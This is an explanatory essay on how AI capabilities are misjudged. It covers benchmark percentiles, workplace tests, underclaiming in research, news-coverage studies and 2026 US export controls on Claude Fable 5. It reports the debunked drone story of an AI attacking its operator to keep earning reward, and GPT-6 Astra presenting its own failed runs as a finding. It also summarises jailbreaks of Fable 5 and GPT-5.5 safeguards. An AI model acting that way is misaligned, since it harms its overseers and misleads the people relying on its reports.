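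By then the testers had also changed the setup. They gave each agent up to 24 hours per project, a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs and, where needed, a powerful graphics processor. A second agent criticized each piece of work, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. The published figures do not separate the effects of these changes from those of newer models, so a reader who attributes the whole sixfold rise to better models may overstate the pace of progress. The higher figure is still the better guide to what an agent could do in July.

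Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two models in the July tests. The Center for AI Safety raised the limit because Fable 5 costs more to run and would otherwise have stopped before finishing. The adjustment is reasonable for measuring capability, but a client who can spend only $50 per project should expect Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3%, to be smaller than the tests showed.

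### The bar exam percentile

In March 2023 OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed a simulated bar exam, the test for admission to legal practice in the United States, "with a score around the top 10% of test takers". The claim spread widely as the "90th percentile". OpenAI based it on a score of 298 out of 400, well above the pass mark in every state that used this version of the exam.

A percentile is the share of a comparison group that scored lower, so it depends on who is in the group. Eric Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance*, found that the 90th percentile was about right for people who took the exam in Illinois in February. Many of them had failed the main sitting the previous July and were trying again, and they tend to score lower than July's candidates. Martínez estimated where the same 298 points would fall in other groups:

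| Compared with | Whole exam | Essays only |
|---|---|---|
| People taking the exam in July | below 69th percentile | about 48th |
| First-time test takers | about 62nd | about 42nd |
| People who passed | about 48th | about 15th |

The last row comes closest to comparing GPT-4 with lawyers, and there GPT-4 ranks slightly below the middle overall and near the bottom in writing. Martínez reproduced the multiple-choice score but questioned the essay score, because the graders had not followed the official method. If the essay grades were too high, so are all these percentiles.

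Readers of the popular version of the claim made an error of comparison by assuming that "test takers" meant a typical group. Many also made an error of scope by concluding that GPT-4 could do a lawyer's work. The exam does not require a candidate to interview a client, manage a case over months or check that a cited decision exists, so even a true 90th percentile score would have been weak evidence of ability at those tasks. GPT-4 is now obsolete, so Martínez's figures should not be used to judge the legal ability of current systems.

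### Equal on an index, unequal at work

The research group Epoch AI has compared AI models' benchmark scores with their performance on its own work. In October 2026 it gave six models 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026), including designing graphics, planning research and drafting short articles. Staff graded the results by hand, using the standards they apply to one another. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of those standards on average.

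These results do not show that AI could do 65% of Epoch's work, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of these outputs if a person had submitted them, and the items that models met may have been the easy ones. In a pilot experiment, for instance, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of its runs returned nothing. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A manager would need to understand the experiment to catch the mistake, which reduces the time the model saves.

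The group repeated the exercise in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two of the Claude models matched a contractor's work on one task, the analysis of a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points higher, although the two roughly tied on the Epoch Capabilities Index. A reviewer relying on the index would have expected them to be equally useful.

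The 17-point gap may not carry over to other workplaces. With 11 equally weighted tasks, as in October, a single task could move a model's average by up to nine points. Epoch's staff also have their own taste in charts and research ideas, which other workplaces may not share. Another test of professional work puts the two models in the opposite order. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) rank GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance, though they call it bad at software engineering. Mowshowitz reports that Astra beat Fable 5.2 substantially, with gains mostly in science-heavy fields.

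These results are compatible because an overall score averages a model's stronger and weaker fields. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch's index for the previous pair of models. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall but trailed it by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A company that used the overall score to choose a model for programming would have chosen the wrong one. The overall score is also less exact than it appears, since Epoch's October 23 newsletter put Fable 5.1 at 166, not 164.

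Task length is another summary measure that generalizes poorly across kinds of work. Researchers often describe an agent by how long the tasks it can complete would take a person, on the assumption that longer tasks are harder. But the Center for AI Safety found that agents' success rates on freelance projects did not fall as the human working time rose. Agents could finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music, which a skilled professional does quickly. A claim that AI can do "two-hour tasks" may therefore be accurate for software but wrong for design work.

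Hand grading is slow and expensive, so evaluators are tempted to let another AI system do it. The Center for AI Safety built such a judge and adjusted it to agree with people on older models. On newer models it passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.3%. In one case, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made by an image generator, but the actual 3D model was malformed, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file. The automated judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so a report based on it could rank them well but more than double their pass rates.

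### Old failures cited as current limits

Researchers who are tired of hype can understate what AI systems can do. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) collects cases in which scholars implied that language systems were much less capable than they were. Many of these cases involved results that had been correct for older models.

In 2017 two researchers showed that adding a distracting sentence to a passage could fool systems that answered questions about it. The best system they tested fell from 81 to 39 on a 100-point accuracy scale. By 2019 a newer model had scored 69 on the same altered passages, making about half as many errors as the 2017 system. Yet an award-winning paper in 2020 cited the 2017 study as evidence about "current deep learning systems".

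Slow publication makes it easy for readers of the literature to compare the successes of new models with the failures of old ones. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on the weaknesses of language models from a 2021 conference. None examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and half examined only BERT, from 2018. On one test of common sense, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while the newer DeBERTa scored 96%.

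Researchers build deliberately difficult test sets by asking people to find questions that a particular model gets wrong, and keeping only those. That model therefore scores 0% on the set, even if it would answer 99% of all questions correctly. Similar models will also do badly, whatever their general ability. Such sets are useful for finding weaknesses, but a low score does not measure how common those weaknesses are. Bowman found papers that cited these scores as evidence of what models cannot do, without mentioning how the questions had been chosen.

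Bowman also examines how scholars used an argument by Emily Bender and Alexander Koller that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning. Bowman accepts the argument if "meaning" requires a link between words and the world outside language. But later papers cited it as if it showed that such a system will translate or answer questions badly, which does not follow.

The practical objection to such claims is that they make researchers less credible. Suppose a company uses a biased program to screen job applicants, and critics say the program does not understand language. The company can see that it sorts applications well enough for its purposes, so it may also ignore the critics when they correctly warn about the bias. Understatement also leaves governments less prepared for stronger systems. Bowman does not defend hype, and thinks it is probably worse in company publicity and the press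 than in research papers.

Since 2021, companies such as Vals AI and Artificial Analysis have started publishing scores on or near the day of a model's release, so anyone can find current results. Academic papers still lag, as Gringras and Salahshoor showed in *Frontier Lag*. Delays also matter more now, because Anthropic released Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 within about six months.

On November 8, a reader commented under Epoch's October article that the best agent on the Remote Labor Index completed 2.5% of projects, and used this to support the article's conclusion. That figure had been correct a year earlier, but the Center for AI Safety had reported 15.8% in July, so the comment understated the best result by a factor of about six.

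Difficult test sets have become more prominent as models have mastered easier ones. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions in many subjects, excluded questions that leading models could already answer. Phan and colleagues, who introduced the exam, reported that the best model scored 8% in early 2025. The score was low partly because of how the questions were chosen. In June 2026 Fable 5 had a blended score of 53%, which includes Opus 4.8's answers to the roughly 9% of questions that were refused and passed to it.

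Bowman proposes that anyone who reports a model's failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. The rule covers only failures because researchers usually check whether a new model can repeat an old success but seldom check whether it still fails where an old one did. Stating which kind of model failed is harder for products with fallbacks, because the named model may not have answered every question. When Fable 5 ranked 94th on GPQA Diamond, most of the points it lost were on questions that classifiers had kept it from seeing.

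## News coverage of what AI systems can do

Few people read system cards, and many get most of their information about AI from the news. Researchers usually study this coverage by coding many articles according to fixed rules. They record each article's tone, topics and sources, but not whether it was right about what a system could do. Tracing a false story back to its source gives better evidence about accuracy, but only for that story.

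### Early work on sources and pitfalls

In 2018 researchers at the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, analysed British media coverage of AI. Nearly 60% of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements, according to the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. Industry also supplied 33% of the unique sources, almost twice as many as academia. These figures suggest that companies strongly influenced what journalists wrote about, but they do not show that the articles were wrong.

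Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) analysed more than 50 stories from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat for *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism*, which describes how articles mislead. One pitfall is describing a tool as if it acted without human supervision, as in a sentence about AI "starting to take over" grading. Another is relying on the seller for information. Their blog, AI Snake Oil, cites a 2021 Financial Times article on software for supervising online exams that quoted almost nobody except the software's creators. They wrote the checklist to help readers and journalists recognize hype, and did not estimate how much of the coverage is misleading.

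### Hype and disappointment in three American newspapers

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles about AI published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Three graduate students coded the articles on 40 variables. They recorded *hype rhetoric* when an article expressed extremely positive or grandiose expectations, and *disappointment rhetoric* when it described AI as falling short of earlier expectations.

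The researchers checked the students' agreement on part of the sample with Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

where Dₒ is the disagreement between coders and Dₑ is the disagreement that chance alone would produce. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The scores were generally above 0.80, so the coders disagreed less than a fifth as much as chance would predict.

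Most articles contained neither hype nor disappointment. Disappointment was more common than hype, and it sometimes shaped a whole article, such as a New York Times piece on the failed ambitions of IBM's Watson. Hype usually took up only a sentence or two and came from people in the industry. Of the articles, 53% mentioned technical shortcomings and 57% described AI as working well. Some did both because they covered several systems or tasks.

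An article's tone depended heavily on whom the journalist quoted. Vicsek and colleagues counted people as invested if they had a stake in the AI product under discussion, including university researchers developing it.

| People quoted | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71.2% | 21.2% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46.1% | 32.2% |
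| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12.2% | 70.7% |
| All articles | 208 | 45.7% | 37.0% |

The sources may have influenced the journalists, but the choice of story may also have determined the sources. A reporter covering a product launch calls the company, while one investigating a biased program looks for its critics. Coverage also varied by newspaper, with benefits dominating in 58% of the Wall Street Journal's articles and 29% of the Washington Post's. Readers can still use the table as a warning, since an article that quotes only a product's developers is unlikely to dwell on its faults.

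### Whether anyone has measured understatement

Disappointment rhetoric is the closest of these measures to understatement, but it compares AI with earlier promises, not with test results. The article on Watson could express disappointment and still be accurate. The coders would also record a shortcoming that an article mentioned even if a newer system no longer had it. Journalists could not test ChatGPT, which was released five months after the period ended, so it would be unfair to treat it as evidence that the newspapers underestimated AI.

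Studies of other newspapers and countries also measure something other than accuracy:

- Nkoala, Matsilele and colleagues (2025), in *AI Hype Through an African Lens*, analysed 724 online articles from 26 African countries, published between June 2022 and December 2023. They found that 36% appeared in technology sections and 19% in business sections, and that Western authors dominated the coverage. They treat this as part of how the media create hype, but a technology section can also publish a careful article. Three of the researchers coded a subset separately and settled their differences by discussion, which makes the final codes consistent but does not show how often they agreed at first.
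- The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of leading newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. The coverage was more critical than the researchers had expected from earlier claims about hype.
- *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) reports a cautionary bias in North American news. Its dataset contains 12,924 articles from 12 sources, with labels for the moral of each story, its keywords, its industry and how positive or negative it was.

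Caution about AI is different from understating its abilities. An article warning that AI will replace accountants is negative in tone but may greatly overstate how well AI does accounting. A cheerful article can also understate a system, for example by reassuring accountants that software will never do their work.

Newer coverage is harder to study because there is so much of it. Vicsek and colleagues note that most analyses of news since ChatGPT's release cover only headlines or parts of articles. Automated coding can handle more text, but it may miss context, such as whether a journalist repeats a company's boast to dispute it. *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025) compares the results of automated and manual coding.

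### The drone that attacked its operator

In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described a simulated test at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. He said an AI-controlled drone had to find and destroy missile sites, with a human giving the final approval. According to Hamilton, training had rewarded the drone for destroying the sites, so it attacked the operator who kept stopping it. He said that after it was trained not to kill the operator, it destroyed the tower the operator used to communicate with it.

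No such test had taken place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* traces the story to the Society's report of the conference, which people shared widely online. On June 2 the Society added a notice that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had meant a thought experiment from outside the military. An Air Force spokesperson also denied that the service had run any such simulation.

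*US colonel causes stir over potential challenges when using generative AI* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2023) reproduces a news report that traces the confusion to the Society's blog post. But according to Hamilton, the error began in the talk. The Society and the first journalists repeated what a senior official had said about his own field, and most reporters would consider such an official a good source. Asking the Air Force for the date of the test or the name of the system could have exposed the problem before publication.

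News outlets corrected the story quickly but unevenly. Jalopnik put the correction in its headline, *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*. Task & Purpose included the denial in its article, but the headline still gives the original claim, *Air Force said AI drone killed its human operator in a simulation*. The War Zone added an update to its article, but the web address still described a drone that "went full terminator". On June 5, three days after the Society's notice, PolitiFact was still checking an Instagram video that told the story as fact.

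Readers of the correction could also make the opposite mistake and conclude that a badly trained system could not behave as the story described. The story was false as a report of a test, but Hamilton said that the Air Force would not need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible. IoT World Today's *AI Drone May ‘Kill’ Its Human Operator to Accomplish Mission* points to a 2016 OpenAI paper in which AI agents behaved in a similar way.

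### Ten Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of unsolved problems. Thomas Bloom, another mathematician, runs a website that lists them and marks each one as open or solved. In October 2025 a mathematician named Sawhney entered one of the problems marked open into ChatGPT, which returned a reference to a published solution. Sawhney and Mark Sellke, who was working at OpenAI, then found published solutions to nine more in the same way.

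eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* follows how the wording changed. The first post about the finding was modest. Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open" and had made partial progress on 11 others. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, announced that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. The error entered with that change. Sellke's words describe the website's list, and Weil's describe the state of mathematics.

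Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation", because GPT-5 had found existing papers he had not known about. Weil deleted the post. Like the bar exam claim, the Erdős claim came from the company that made the model, but this time an expert corrected it almost immediately. The Decoder's early coverage included the correction.

As the correction spread, some coverage began to understate what GPT-5 had done. Olson (2025) wrote in a Bloomberg column, *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, that the model had "simply scraped answers off the internet" and presented them as its own. By Bloom's account, GPT-5 had found references, including papers that the person who maintained the list had missed. Finding such papers takes some skill, since an old paper may state the same problem in different terms or solve it in passing. Olson began the column by questioning OpenAI's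 progress towards superintelligence, but a misleading post by an executive is weak evidence about that progress.

In the months that followed, AI tools helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the solved category, according to a webpage started by the mathematician Terence Tao. Most of that help was literature search, but in many cases the tools combined existing theorems into a proof. Physics World describes how one person solved problem 1196 by giving it directly to a language model.

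These later proofs do not make Weil's claim correct, because GPT-5 had not produced the ten solutions in October 2025. But by the end of 2026, AI systems could clearly do more than copy existing mathematics. Anyone who still cites the episode to show otherwise is treating an old result as current, the habit that Bowman criticized among researchers.

### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested *reasoning models*, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on four kinds of puzzle. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before answering. The researchers made each puzzle gradually harder and gave each model 25 attempts at each level. Ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on easy puzzles, reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and both kinds scored close to zero on the hardest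 ones. The reasoning models also wrote less as they approached the point of failure, although they had room to write more.

Shojaee and colleagues tested AI reasoning models on four puzzles, which they acknowledge are a "narrow slice" of reasoning tasks. News reports made broader claims. The Guardian reported the results under the headline *Advanced AI suffers 'complete accuracy collapse' in face of complex problems* (2025). MacRumors reported in *Apple Research Questions AI Reasoning Models Just Days Before WWDC* (2025) that the models relied on pattern matching "rather than genuine reasoning".

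The overgeneralization began in the paper and grew in the coverage, which left out the puzzles on which reasoning helped. The paper's title calls thinking an illusion, and the phrase "complete accuracy collapse" comes from its abstract. Shojaee and colleagues also write that their results suggest "fundamental barriers" to reasoning that works across many kinds of problem, and they say only near the end that the puzzles are narrow.

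#### How a small error rate can look like a collapse

One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi. A player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With N disks, the shortest solution takes 2^N − 1 moves. The researchers counted an attempt as a failure if it contained any wrong move.

If a model makes each move correctly with probability q, and its errors are independent, its chance of completing the shortest solution is

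q^(2^N − 1)

This produces a steep fall even if the model is equally good at every move:

| Disks | Moves | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

The calculation is simplified because it assumes a constant error rate, which would not predict that Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes made its first mistake earlier with 12 disks than with ten. The calculation still shows why a score near zero on a long puzzle does not mean that the model lacks a method for solving it.

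#### The technical replies

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, appeared within days and objects to three of the puzzles. Lawsen wrote it with Claude Opus, which did most of the writing.

The clearest objection is that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues asked models to move pairs of people across a river, with rules about who could be left together, and increased the number of pairs. Their boat held three people, which makes the puzzle impossible with more than five pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) confirms the flaw and repeats the experiment with only solvable versions. The flaw invalidates the results for the impossible puzzles but does not explain all the failures. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves.

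Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space, or chose to stop, when they had to write out every move of the Tower of Hanoi. An earlier version of the reply put the limit at six or seven disks because it assumed that the models had to write out every intermediate state. Commenters pointed out that they do not. If a model lists only its final moves, at about ten tokens (word fragments) per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens allows about 12 disks. Most models failed before nine disks, which Lawsen takes as a sign that they cut long answers short. One model did write that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". But this explanation does not fit all the results either, because with eight disks the models typically made a wrong move after about 50 of the 255 moves rather than stopping early.

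The third objection is that the instructions for a block-stacking puzzle asked for a solution in the fewest moves, but the scoring program accepted any valid solution. The models may therefore have been attempting a harder problem than the one the researchers scored.

Lawsen then asked several models for a short computer program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They did so with "very high accuracy", though Lawsen ran too few trials to give a reliable rate. This result is compatible with Apple's, because a model that writes a program with the correct method may still make mistakes when it lists hundreds of moves itself. Shojaee and colleagues found that giving models the solution method did not help them list the moves, which suggests that the models had trouble carrying out the steps.

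These models could therefore solve a 15-disk puzzle if they were allowed to write and run a program, but probably not if they had to list all 32,767 moves. The claim that they could not reason understates their abilities because it considers only the second condition. The results provide little evidence about current systems, since all the models date from early 2025 or before.

Some readers drew a narrower conclusion from the start. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper*, Willison (2025) compared the paper to other trick questions that expose weaknesses in language models, and linked to an essay arguing that the replies to Apple fell short. The dispute reached at least the trade press, where Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025) mentioned the rebuttals directly below its headline and described the models as able to reason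 "up to a point". Unlike in the drone story, journalists had no simple correction to pass on, because most of Apple's measurements stood and the dispute was about what they meant.

### Builder.ai and the 700 engineers

Builder.ai, a London company backed by Microsoft, offered to build apps with the help of an AI system called Natasha. In May 2025 it announced plans to declare bankruptcy. Two Bloomberg stories that year were about the company's finances rather than whether its AI was real. *Startup Builder.ai Overestimated Sales by 300% to Creditors* (2025) reported that the company had projected 2024 sales of $220 million, while actual sales were about $50 million. *Builder.ai Faked Deals With VerSe to Inflate Sales, Sources Say* (2025) followed on May 31 with allegations of sham transactions with another company.

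Within days, other outlets published a more memorable story. The Express Tribune's *Microsoft-backed Builder.ai bankrupt after ‘AI’ powered by 700 Indian engineers* (2025) said that Builder.ai's "neural network" was really a workforce in India. International Business Times UK's *Builder.ai Collapses* described "Indians pretending to be bots" in its headline. Both articles also cited Bloomberg's reporting on the company's troubles, which may have made the claim about the engineers look better supported than it was.

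Gergely Orosz interviewed former employees for *Builder.ai did not “fake AI with 700 engineers”*, published in The Pragmatic Engineer, his newsletter for software engineers. About 15 engineers had built Natasha's code generator, which used GPT and Claude models to plan, write and test code. The company also paid between 500 and 1,000 outside developers in several countries to build apps for its customers. Orosz thinks the figure of 700 probably came from this second group.

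The error seems to have started with a post on X by a self-described crypto enthusiast, which the Financial Times identified as the source. It described developers who worked alongside an AI tool as people impersonating one. A finance writer then shared the claim with more than 500,000 followers on LinkedIn, and many publications quoted the post. The story was also technically implausible. By 2024, language models could write code in minutes, so having 700 people pretend to be a chatbot would have been slower and more expensive than using a real one.

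The former employees had an interest in defending their work, since they feared that the scandal would damage their careers. But their account is detailed and fits the company's 2021 marketing, which openly mentioned a "network of geeks". Reports that Builder.ai had no AI understated the product. However, the former employees' account does not show how well Natasha worked or how much of each customer's app it wrote, so the company may still have exaggerated how much of the work its AI did.

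Orosz's own newsletter had repeated the false claim. *The Pulse #137* (Orosz, 2025), published on June 12, opened with the correction. Other outlets were less thorough. MobyGeek's *Builder.ai Collapse Exposes Massive AI Fraud in Tech Industry* presents the X post as the exposure of a fraud. The correction reached readers who followed software news closely, but someone searching for Builder.ai could still find the false claim reported as fact.

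### From single stories to an error rate

These four stories all contain known mistakes, so they can't show how often the news is wrong. They also can't show whether overstatement is more common than understatement. The first reports overstated AI's abilities in the drone and Erdős stories and understated them in the Apple and Builder.ai stories, but a different choice of stories would have produced a different balance.

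The stories probably also overrepresent errors that are easy to check. The Air Force knew whether it had run a simulation, Bloom knew what the website's labels meant, and former employees knew what they had built. An inflated accuracy figure for a hospital tool is much harder to check. The Michigan test of Epic's sepsis model was published three years after the model was released, and until then journalists who repeated a figure like Epic's would have had little reason to correct it.

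To estimate a rate, researchers could check a random sample of articles against the best tests available on the day of publication. If a share p of n articles turned out to be wrong, the margin of error at 95% confidence would be roughly

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A sample of 208 articles, the number in Vicsek and colleagues' study, would be large enough for a useful estimate, with a margin of error of about four percentage points if the error rate were 10%. Checking the articles would be much harder than sampling them, because even scientific papers often leave out details of the system and the test, as Gringras and Salahshoor found.

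## The US order against Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The US government had never before restricted the release of a leading AI model. Officials acted three days after the release, once they heard that Amazon researchers could get around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Whether the order rested on a misjudgement depends largely on whether the researchers' report showed an ability that only Fable 5 had.

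### From release to restoration

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public but gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, only to members of Project Glasswing, a program for trusted organizations that look for flaws in their own software. Most of the dates below come from Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases both products |
| June 11 | Amazon tells US officials about the way round the safeguard |
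| June 12 | The Commerce Department sends its order, and Anthropic takes both products offline |
| June 26 | The department lets a set of US organizations use Mythos 5 again |
| June 30 | The department lifts the controls |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns |

Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) traces the order to a scheduled call on another subject between Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, and White House officials. Jassy mentioned what his researchers had found, and the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials.

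At 1 p.m. the next day, according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both products down. The written order arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m. The order did not apply to US citizens, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut out everyone.

A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had given officials the release date several times and that they had not objected. A person close to the company said in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

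### What the Amazon report showed

Amazon's researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite safeguards meant to stop it from looking for them. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic accepts that this happened, and the dispute is about what a user gained from it. An attacker gains little by getting past Fable 5's safeguards if other public models find the same flaws, but if only the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can find them, the failure made a rare ability available to the public.

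Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in the report and says that many weaker ones could identify them, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit demonstration, and the eight it names include Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker model than Fable 5. If these results are right, the report showed no uplift over tools that anyone could already use.

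The comparison covers only what the researchers demonstrated. Let D be the tasks in Amazon's report, B all the tasks that the same technique would make possible, and W the tasks that weaker models can do. Anthropic's results support

D ⊆ W

The government feared that some of B lies outside W. The results do not rule this out, because D may be only a small part of B. A stronger test would apply the technique to tasks that Mythos 5 can do and Opus 4.8 cannot, and count how many Fable 5 completes. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no ability specific to Mythos 5, but its announcement does not describe such a test. It also gives no success rates, prompts or numbers of attempts, so readers cannot tell whether the weaker models needed more help than Fable 5 did.

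Anthropic had much to gain from this result. Investors had recently valued the company at $965 billion, it had filed to go public, and its most powerful products were off the market. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and stood to lose from the order. That makes it less likely that Amazon invented a problem, but it doesn't help show that the problem was unique to Fable 5. Jassy himself told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies.

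Katie Moussouris, who runs a company that helps organizations handle software flaws, read the report and agreed with Anthropic. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. The planted flaws matter because a model could not have memorized them from training data. Anthropic's first statement mentioned only "previously known, minor vulnerabilities". Moussouris judged that the model had done ordinary defensive work and that no one should call it a bypass. She sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee and has long experience with software export controls. But Anthropic chose her and gave her the report, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

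The most neutral judge would be the Commerce Department's testing group, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". This is a company's summary of a regulator's opinion, and safeguards that are strong overall can still fail in a case that matters. Anthropic does not say that CAISI compared Fable 5 with other models on the flaws in the report. CAISI may not have been free to give its own account. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75* cites reports that officials had told CAISI in early June to stop publishing its evaluations.

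### The government's account

Officials described a much larger failure than Anthropic did. According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026), a WIRED story, the administration still believed after a meeting on June 15 that users could disable some of Fable 5's safeguards and reach Mythos's stronger hacking abilities. The reports differ on how much of those abilities the researchers had reached. Axios' sources spoke of "portions" of them, while Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a workaround that gave access to all of them.

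A senior White House official said that the National Security Agency had verified Amazon's findings, and officials regarded this as "proof". Politico published the claim, and We Got This Covered repeated it. Verification would show that the technique worked, but not that other models could not do the same things. On that point, the officials relied on a broader comparison. One told Axios that they did not consider other models national security threats because none surpassed the bar that Mythos had set.

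Anthropic's own statements give that comparison some support. The company says Mythos 5 is better at finding and exploiting flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts, and it had kept earlier versions from the public for that reason. The Center for AI Safety argues that if people can easily get past Fable 5's safeguards, the government had foreseeable grounds to step in. That conclusion follows, but only if the safeguards are in fact easy to get past. Officials compared Mythos 5 with other models, while Anthropic compared the output in Amazon's report with the output of other models, so the two comparisons could both be correct.

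Officials also complained about Anthropic's behavior. The senior official who spoke to Fox Business blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, and a source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company was "overly confident". Politico quoted another official calling the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". People close to Anthropic dispute this. They say that the first call contained a demand to withdraw the model but no details of the threat, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

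The only testimony on the record came a month later. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". Asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he replied that assessment was CAISI's job. He did not describe any test or result.

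### The security professionals' letter

On June 14, cybersecurity leaders published an open letter asking the government to lift the order. More than 80 executives and experts signed it, including security leaders at Nvidia and Adobe. SC Media reports that Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, headed the group.

According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, the experts wrote that models of the Mythos class are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good" compared with other leading models they used every day, and that people could reproduce the reported findings with GPT-5.5, older Claude models and Kimi. They also pointed out that the order did not cover OpenAI's Daybreak, which offers similar help with finding and repairing flaws.

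The signers knew the competing tools well, so their letter is useful evidence about what those tools could do. It is weaker evidence about the Amazon report, which almost none of them had read. The letter is also in some tension with Anthropic's description of Mythos 5 as more effective than any other model. A model can be better than its rivals without being far ahead of them, but the more accurate the letter is, the more Anthropic's publicity had encouraged officials to see Mythos as more exceptional than it was.

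AI Village's *On Fable and Export Controls*, a statement by a group that helped draft the letter, objects to the standard behind the order. It argues that a determined person can get past any language model's safeguards, so a rule demanding perfect resistance would catch every company. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, gives examples. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute took six hours to find a technique that broadly defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards. The institute also found a way past Fable 5's safeguards within hours. Anthropic disclosed this in the document it published with the model, so an official who had read it would have known before June 11 that the safeguards were imperfect.

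### Reasons other than the bypass

The Amazon report can't explain the whole order. It concerned a bypass of a safeguard on Fable 5, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to selected organizations. The department then restored Mythos 5 first, to more than 100 US companies and federal agencies. That sequence fits better with a concern about who was using the model than with a concern about the bypass alone.

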